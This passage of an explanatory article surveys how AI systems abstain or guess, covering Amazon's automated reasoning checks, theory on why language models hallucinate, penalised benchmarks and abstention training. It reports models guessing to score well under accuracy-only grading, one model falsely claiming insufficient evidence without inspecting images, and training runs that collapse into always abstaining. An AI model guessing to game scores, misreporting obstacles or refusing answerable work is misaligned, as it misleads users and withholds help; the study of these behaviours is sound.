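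The system abstains only partly because the translators disagree. Even with a single translation, it failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 correct answers.

At the strictest setting, Amazon's system withheld approval from 1,510 of the 1,689 answers, or 89%, and 962 of those were correct. The published tables do not separate "invalid" from the other findings, so the share left undecided is unknown. For a correct answer, "invalid" is an error, while "satisfiable" or "translation ambiguous" is a needless abstention.

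### What 99% means

The system approved 179 answers, of which 10 were incorrect, so the error rate among approved answers was 5.6%. This is the selective risk, if approving counts as answering. Soundness was higher, at 99.4%, because it is calculated over all 1,689 decisions, including the 1,510 in which the system approved nothing.

A checker that approved no answers would have a soundness of 100%. One that approved 179 answers at random would score about 96.5%, since only a third of the examples were incorrect. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure "rewards abstention", so they also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers wanted to know how often a request would lead to a wrong approval. That is a reasonable question for a company, but a customer reading an approved answer needs the other figure.

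The advertised "up to 99% accuracy" most likely refers to soundness. Accuracy usually counts both approving correct answers and not approving incorrect ones as successes. By that measure, the system scored 42.4%, while approving every answer would have scored 67%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still advertised up to 99% accuracy in June 2026.

In the same test, three runs of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged each answer, and all had to agree. They approved 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones, an error rate of 7.6% among approved answers. That was only two percentage points higher than the Amazon system's rate, and they approved more than twice as many correct answers. Newer models may do better. LINC, another method that combines a language model with a solver, approved only one incorrect answer, but it approved just 75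 correct ones and failed to produce a verdict on 696 of the 1,689 tries.

Amazon ran these tests on its own product, using a version of the dataset that it has not released. An and colleagues also warn that answers altered by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes language models actually make. No independent test of the 99% claim appears to have been published. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), written outside Amazon, critiques the method without testing it. It argues that combining language models with formal logic requires more rigour than people who generate code casually are likely to supply, unless the whole process is automatic.

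Amazon's case study of Ryanair's refund policy suggests that people are needed to correct the rules that language models extract. Researchers compared the extracted rules with a version that people had spent several hours correcting. The corrections raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced the number of incorrect answers approved from 2 to 0. The researchers call this 100% soundness, but 20 approvals without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. They had also run some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

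### Rewriting an answer until it passes

An application can send the finding back to the chatbot and ask for a better answer. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, and the share of answers found valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Most of the gain came from "satisfiable" answers, to which the chatbot could add the missing condition. Only 24.6% of the answers that started as "translation ambiguous" became valid within five rounds, because the problem was often in the policy's variables rather than the answer.

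The system itself counted these approvals, so the figures don't show how many of the rewritten answers were correct. Each round also gives an incorrect answer another chance to pass. The checks took an average of 5 to 15 seconds per answer in the researchers' implementation.

### Errors that pass the check

The solver's proofs are only as reliable as the rules they start from. In one of AWS's examples, a document requires "12+ months of tenure", which would normally include an employee with exactly 12 months, but the corrected rule grants leave only when tenureMonths is greater than 12. With the second rule also in place, the system would reject a correct answer about that employee as "invalid" and approve one that wrongly denied her leave.

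The system can detect some wrong rules because they contradict others. Ryanair's policy begins by denying refunds to passengers whose flight operated without them, but a later section makes an exception for passengers who were denied boarding. The language models extracted both as unconditional rules, so the system returned "impossible" for a question about denied boarding and identified the two conflicting rules. The 12-month rules do not conflict with each other, so someone has to compare them with the document. AWS makes this easier by providing a report that links each rule to its source sentences.

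The solver can also correctly prove a mistranslated claim. Suppose an employee with two years' service asks whether they qualify for leave, the chatbot wrongly says no, and all three models translate "two years" as tenureMonths = 2. The solver proves that someone with two months' service is not eligible, and the system returns "valid" with a confidence of 1.0. As with the misread Sudoku clue, the error is in the solver's input. The confidence score can miss it because it measures only whether the models' translations agree, and the models can all make the same mistake.

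*FCP* (2026) documents such a shared mistake in a different system, which checks programs written by language models. The program had to reject any load that would take a gift card over its $500 limit, but the instructions left open whether a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more counted toward that limit. Read literally, the instructions required the program to accept a load of $495.01. Two independent translators and the three models that wrote the programs all counted the bonus, which meant rejecting that load. The system therefore certified three violations as correct.

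The researchers then added a translator instructed to choose a reading that the other translators had not chosen. Wherever this reading changed the meaning of a requirement, the system referred the question to the author. The three false certificates disappeared, but the researchers had designed this step after seeing the failure.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another test in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. A program translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. This can reveal unstable translations, but it can miss an error in the first translation. If "two years" first becomes tenureMonths = 2, the English version may read "two months", and the second translation will again give 2.

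A "valid" finding covers only the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the system may find the statement valid. It will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, which AWS advises customers to treat as a warning. An application that shows every "valid" answer without checking that list would miss the warning.

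## Language models that guess at factual questions

Amazon's checks need a written policy to compare an answer with. Questions about a person's birthday or the title of a dissertation usually have no such policy, so it matters a great deal whether the language model abstains when it doesn't know. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The figures come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. The last column can be calculated from the others.

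| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

A leaderboard that shows only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, ranks o4-mini two points above the newer model, although o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. For every 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than the newer model, with 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

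The newer model is still unreliable, since more than half of its answers were wrong. Some of its abstentions were probably unnecessary too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that it becomes more accurate than o4-mini when the instructions state how the test treats errors. When the test scores only accuracy, those instructions tell both models to make their best guess.

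### From predicting text to guessing

That paper, published in *Nature*, revises a preprint by the same four researchers, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). Its first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The result, a base model, gives a probability to every text it could produce. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that matches its training text well will produce falsehoods even if that text contains none.

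The proof relates producing statements to classifying them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones chosen at random, and a program has to label each as valid or not. Any base model can do this job. The program labels a statement valid if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. The theorem is then

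model's error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often they occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. It compares the model's probabilities with the frequency of statements in text, whereas calibration in the usual sense compares confidence with accuracy.

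The program can go wrong in two ways, and each one requires the model to produce falsehoods:

- It may accept a share a of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together the model produces them with a probability of more than a.
- It may reject a share r of the true statements. The model then spends a probability of about r, give or take δ, on statements below the threshold. True statements can use up at most |V|/|E| of this, so the rest goes to false ones.

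The model's error rate is therefore at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Half of the test statements are true and half are false, so a + r is twice the misclassification rate.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is true and the other 364 are false. Because 1/365 is just below the threshold of 1/364, the program rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies only the true statements, for a misclassification rate of 50%. With δ = 0, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model names the wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

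A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text very poorly. Its δ would be so large that the theorem would set no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could abstain on all other questions and never hallucinate.

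### Facts seen only once

The theory also gives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these mentions are the only one for that person. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention concerns somebody new is about 20%. A base model that matches the text will still name a date for these new people, and it will nearly always be wrong. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%.

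The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once. Their number matters because it indicates how many birthdays the text leaves out.

The exact bound in the preprint is lower because it subtracts allowances for lucky guesses and for chance variation in the training text. With δ = 0, the 20% becomes about 18% for 100 million mentions and about 8% for one million. For a few thousand mentions, the bound is uninformative. The simple rule is therefore safe only for very large collections of facts.

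Kalai and colleagues also idealise the setting by assuming that the training text is free of errors and that the questions resemble it. Their theory extends an earlier one by Kalai and Vempala, which had no separate notion of truth. According to *Innovation* (2026), the earlier theory counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The newer theory divides statements into valid and false ones, which is closer to what people mean by hallucination.

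Language models can also make errors because they use a poor method, even when they have all the information they need. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

### Scoring that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers train a model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this stage because developers choose between models by their accuracy on benchmarks. A right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores nothing, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Even guessing a random date for someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining.

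The preprint examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA (science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Nine of them mark each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn some credit there, but perhaps less than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

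*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends the argument to four older benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, none of which rewards abstention. It adds that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a good chance of being right. On an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. The paper also finds the same incentive in training. When developers train a model by rewarding right answers to the maths problems in GSM8K, a wrong number and an admission of ignorance both receive zero reward.

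Web search doesn't remove the incentive, as Kalai and colleagues note, because guessing still pays whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The argument proves that guessing raises a model's expected score under these rules, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing the rules cause. I think OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models is evidence that the rules are only part of the cause. Accuracy dominated the leaderboards when each model came out, yet one abstained on 1% of the questions and the other on 52%. A developer can evidently reduce guessing a great deal without waiting for the leaderboards to change, if it accepts a loss of two points of accuracy.

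### A stated penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues propose that a benchmark should pick a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention none. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. This is Chow's rule with the benchmark setting the costs.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
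|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At t = 0.75, a model should answer if it is 80% likely to be right and abstain if it is 60% likely to be right. The preprint gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is worthwhile only above about 99% confidence.

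School examinations have long used penalties for wrong answers. The new part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an "open rubric", and to do this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is stated, one model can do well at every level by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

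Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy for hallucination on SimpleQA, with and without stated penalties for wrong answers, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. Without a stated penalty, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to leave it out. With stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, it improved every model's score at every penalty. The instructions forbade abstaining at a penalty of zero, so there the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

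The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the remedy, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### Models that ignore the number

A rise in abstention doesn't prove that a model is applying the threshold, t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At t = 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, although a higher threshold should raise it.

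Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. Some models also declined a question at a low threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stays the same. For one version, this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

The problem may have been that the models had no good estimate of their own accuracy, so Moon supplied one in the prompt. For instance, Moon told a model that a proposed answer was 80% likely to be correct, and the model had to give that answer or abstain. It should have answered at a threshold of 0.5 and abstained at 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.04. They evidently responded to the option to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold.

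The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the threshold, so model size may partly explain the failure. Moon also tried leaving the decision to a program outside the model. The program prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct, uses labelled questions to convert the result into a probability, and compares that probability with the threshold t, so raising the threshold can't lead to more answers. But when Moon fitted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the method did worse at t = 0.75 than adding the "I abstain" line. Distribution shift causes the same problem for thresholds on image classifiers.

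### Calibration after pretraining

Later training can also make a pretrained model's confidence less accurate. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues reprints two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give responses that earn a reward, the probabilities no longer matched it closely.

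The theory gives a reason why models are well calibrated after pretraining. If a model's probabilities were too low for the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to remove such errors. Reinforcement learning optimizes a different objective and may bring them back.

Moon provides newer evidence from 500 multiple-choice questions and the same twelve versions of small models. Developers first trained each model to imitate example answers, and then to produce the kind of response raters prefer. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose by 9.3 percentage points between these two stages. This agrees with the GPT-4 charts, but Moon's comparison begins after pretraining and covers four related training recipes, so it can't show how large the change is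 in current leading models.

The poor calibration may also be easy to fix. Moon cites a 2022 study in which models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single temperature parameter. Guo and colleagues found the same fix for image classifiers.

When the *Nature* paper says that models *should* be poorly calibrated after this later training, it means calibrated against the training text. A model that says "I don't know" where that text would have given a date no longer matches the text, but its confidence can still match its accuracy.

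### A default "can't answer" signal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the mechanism that makes a model abstain. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept, and traced how these strengthen or suppress one another.

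One group of features, active by default when a user asks a question, leads the model to respond that it can't answer. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this default. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball. Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it answers that it doesn't know. Artificially switching off the default made the model answer that Batkin played chess. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

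The mechanism also suggests how some hallucinations arise. A name can be familiar enough to switch off the default even when the model lacks the fact requested. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Familiarity with a person is a poor guide to whether the model has learned his birthday or publications, which are the kind of rarely mentioned facts that the theory of Kalai and colleagues covers.

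The researchers traced the features in a simplified copy of the model, which only partly reproduces its behaviour, and examined a few examples. Other mechanisms may determine when larger or newer models abstain.

### Current models

Some benchmarks now penalise errors. One is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on business, law, health, software and other fields. Its prompt, as reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty, so it falls short of an open rubric. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer and a confidence threshold of 50% for answering.

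The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero when the benchmark was new. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and missing answers for five models, calculated from published accuracy, net scores and, for Gemini 4 Carbon, the hallucination rate. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Date of results | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Net score |
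|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Late 2025 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Summer 2026 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The October results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision that dropped questions that had become too easy. Even so, the share of wrong answers has clearly fallen since 2025, and accuracy has risen.

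The last two rows show the same pattern as o4-mini and its successor, but with much better models. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, nine points above Gemini 4 Carbon, but makes more than four times as many errors. Carbon scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. With a penalty of 3, Fable would score about 2 and Carbon about 45. Even with a penalty of 9, Carbon would stay above zero, the score for abstaining on every question. All four models in the 2025–26 SimpleQA test scored below zero at that penalty. The questions and prompts differ, however, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

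Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. This rate is easy to misread. Fable's is 69% (22 out of 32), although only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, but right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100% of the same total.

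A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very few questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate on the older version of the benchmark, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model far too small to hold much knowledge. OpenAI similarly notes that a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge its confidence. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, compared with Carbon's 59%.

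Penalised scoring is now also used in a general leaderboard, since Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. This meets part of the demand by Kalai and colleagues, but the other tests in the index keep their own scoring.

Some developers now report knowledge and abstention separately. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, plots abstention against a second score that rewards right answers on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, in English and Arabic. The six Jais models mostly abstained when they could not give the right answer, while two of the three leading models in the comparison nearly always guessed. The Jais developers ran this test on their own models.

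## Language models faced with unanswerable questions

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has an answer, so a model that abstains on one of them lacks some knowledge. Other questions can't be answered by any model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give her dog, without stating the dog's weight.

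Suppose a language model is asked how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, but isn't told the dog's weight. A 4 kg dog should get 20 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so the question has no single answer. "Insufficient data" here means that a fact about this dog is missing, and no amount of training could supply it. The model could ask for the weight or explain how to calculate the dose from it. If it assumes 20 kg and answers 100 mg, its arithmetic is right, but a 4 kg dog would get five times the prescribed dose.

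### Questions without a definite answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. In the table, the example about the dog's dose comes from the paper, and the others are invented.

| Kind of question | Reason to abstain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | The case lacks a fact that the answer depends on | The dose for a dog of unknown weight |
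| Unclear intent | The question could mean several things | "How long does it take?" |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" |
| Unknown answer | Nobody knows | "How many planets have life on them?" |
| Outdated knowledge | The answer may have changed since training | "Who won last night's match?" |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | "Are cats better than dogs?" |

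Kirichenko and colleagues took 17 of the datasets from earlier research and made the other three from maths and science tests. For those three, they kept each original problem and added a copy with the text before the question removed. Suppose a problem reads "A shelter feeds each of its 12 dogs 300 grams a day. How many kilograms does it use in a week?" The original has an answer, 25.2, but the copy would contain only the second sentence. This should make the missing information easier to notice than if a single number were removed.

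A response counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt, points out what can't be answered, or answers only part of the question. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and response and labels the response as an abstention or not. Its labels agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, so a difference of a few points between two models may come from labeling errors.

The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A model that abstained on every question would have perfect recall, so Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found that it was generally high.

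Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a medical dataset. Size hardly helped, since versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights had almost the same average recall.

### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, was 24% lower on average after reasoning training. It fell even on maths and science questions, although writing out intermediate steps makes reasoning models better at maths.

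One of the two models, s1.1, became more accurate when the researchers let it reason for longer. But its recall did not improve on one set of maths problems with missing information and fell on another. The same experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and the models often invented the missing facts. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the training reward, since rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, as it does on benchmarks. They also tested successive versions of another model, Tülu 3, and found that recall dropped after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, however, recall had already dropped sharply when the model learned to imitate example responses, so the reward is not the only cause.

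Two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general effect, but later studies found similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and attributed their weakness on unanswerable questions to reasoning training. The models' reasoning was at least as long for these questions as for answerable ones.

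*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 robot instructions, each with a picture. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the picture didn't contain the object named in the instruction, but only 2.6% of the time when several objects fitted the description. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason more made it abstain less.

### Results on the newest models

Newer models did much better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark of questions about satellite images. Twelve of its questions lack sufficient evidence, and each model attempted each one three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of the 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. But every answer field accepted "insufficient evidence", which makes abstaining easier than in a chat, where the model has to raise the problem itself.

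Some of the newest models also abstained on many questions that have answers. The table covers 41 such questions, for which a model has to recognise something and needs a map. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained (of 123 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 5 | 57 |
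| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 1 | 72 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35 | 6 | 82 |

GPT-6 Astra gave only one wrong answer, 24 fewer than GPT-6 Sol, but it also gave 38 fewer right answers. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

When Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models abstained on recognition questions, they had typically made only two or three tool calls and mostly had not looked at an image. When they answered, they had typically made five to ten. Astra declined 25 recognition questions on every attempt, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly all three times. So at least some of Astra's reports of insufficient evidence were false, and looking at the images first might have prevented them.

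### Confidence scores for written answers

One way to make a model decline is to score its answers and withhold those below a cut-off. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare four scores:

- Token probabilities: A model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one) that it writes. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give −0.51, the same as two probabilities of 0.6.
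- P(True): A second prompt shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".
- Semantic entropy: The model answers ten more times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, a split of seven and three gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. Lower entropy means higher confidence.
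- A probe: A small classifier reads the model's internal activity at the end of a response and predicts whether the answer is right. Training it requires answers that someone has already marked.

Zhang and colleagues compared token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy as ways to choose which answers to factual questions to withhold, withholding the same number with each method. Of the withheld answers, 59% were wrong when chosen by token probabilities, 75% when chosen by P(True) and 85% when chosen by semantic entropy.

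These scores estimate whether an answer is right, so they are poor at detecting questions that have no answer. A model that always assumes the dog weighs 20 kg will answer 100 mg ten times out of ten, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and found that the signal needed to separate right answers from wrong ones differs from the signal needed to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so a single cut-off cannot do both.

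A system can instead check the question separately. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tests this on tax questions, some of which contain contradictory facts. One call to a language model solves the question while another looks for a contradiction, and the system abstains if the second call finds one. The method achieved abstention rates of 70–83%, while accuracy on questions without a contradiction fell by 0 to 5.1 percentage points.

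### A cut-off with an error bound

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, choose the cut-off so that the error rate among the answers given stays below a limit set by the user. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's method for image classifiers, theirs calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. It uses a set of marked questions to calculate this bound for every possible cut-off, then selects the cut-off that accepts the most answers while keeping the bound within the limit.

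They compare two bounds. The Hoeffding bound is

observed error rate + √( log(1/γ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of accepted answers and γ is the permitted probability that the bound is too low. The Clopper–Pearson bound comes from the exact binomial calculation used earlier for the shelter's photographs. With 6 errors in 600 answers and γ = 0.05, the Hoeffding bound is 6.0% and the exact one is 1.96%. To certify a 5% limit with no errors at all, the first needs 600 accepted answers and the second only 59.

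Dong and Shinnou tested the method on older open models. They randomly split the questions 100 times into a set for choosing the cut-off and a set for testing. The table shows results for trivia questions from TriviaQA, using the exact bound. Coverage is the average over the splits in which the method found a cut-off.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage at a 5% limit | Splits without a cut-off at 5% | Coverage at a 10% limit |
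|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |

At the 5% limit, Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions than the more accurate Qwen2.5-14B, probably because Llama's scores ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

The guarantee assumes that the marked questions and users' questions are exchangeable, and that the model and its settings do not change. If users start leaving out facts that the marked questions always included, the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on how answers are marked. For TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee limits dissimilar answers, some of which may be correct.

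The theorem also requires K cut-offs fixed in advance, with the permitted failure probability split equally among them. The published algorithm takes its cut-offs from the marked questions and gives each one the full probability. Dong and Shinnou justify this with "fixed-sequence testing", which tries cut-offs in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest cut-off that passes, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

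The average error rates were mostly below the limits, but averages don't show how often individual splits exceeded them. When a cut-off is rarely found, the few that are found also deserve suspicion, because finding no cut-off is a valid outcome under the theorem. Vicuna-7B got a cut-off for the 5% limit in only one split, and its error rate there was 5.7%.

### Rewarding abstention during training

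Developers can also train the model itself to decide when to abstain. R-Tuning, an early method, checks which training questions the model gets right and teaches it to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" to its answers. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

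Rewarding a language model for abstaining can lead it to abstain every time. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for a right answer, c for an abstention and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. In one run with c = 0.4, a standard training method produced a model that abstained on every training problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it hardly ever produces a right answer for the reward to reinforce, and Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero.

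Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains towards solving problems. In the setting where the standard method failed, the new method answered 21% of problems correctly and abstained on 58%.

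The logarithms also change the best policy. Suppose a model has a fixed chance q of solving a problem and can choose only how often to answer. To maximize the formula, the model should always answer when q is at least c, and answer a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time when q is lower. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it should answer 40% of the time, whereas under Chow's rule it should always abstain.

Arora and colleagues trained one model to follow five instructions, each setting a different level of caution, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On AIME, a maths competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% of the problems to 8.9%, and right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of the problems had been answered correctly before, so the model lost at least about 15% of its right answers, and at least a third of the answers it still gave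 were wrong.

The same model, trained only on maths, also became better at recognising unanswerable questions. Its average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on AbstentionBench rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size scored 0.590. This supports the view that reasoning training does harm largely through its rewards, which developers can change.

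### Stating the payoffs in the prompt

The easiest approach is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing when a model should not give a definite answer. The prompt raised recall for ordinary and reasoning models without much loss of precision.

Another option is to tell the model what right answers, errors and abstentions are worth. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) describes I-CALM, a method in which the model is given these payoffs, asked for its confidence, and told to favour truthful responses.

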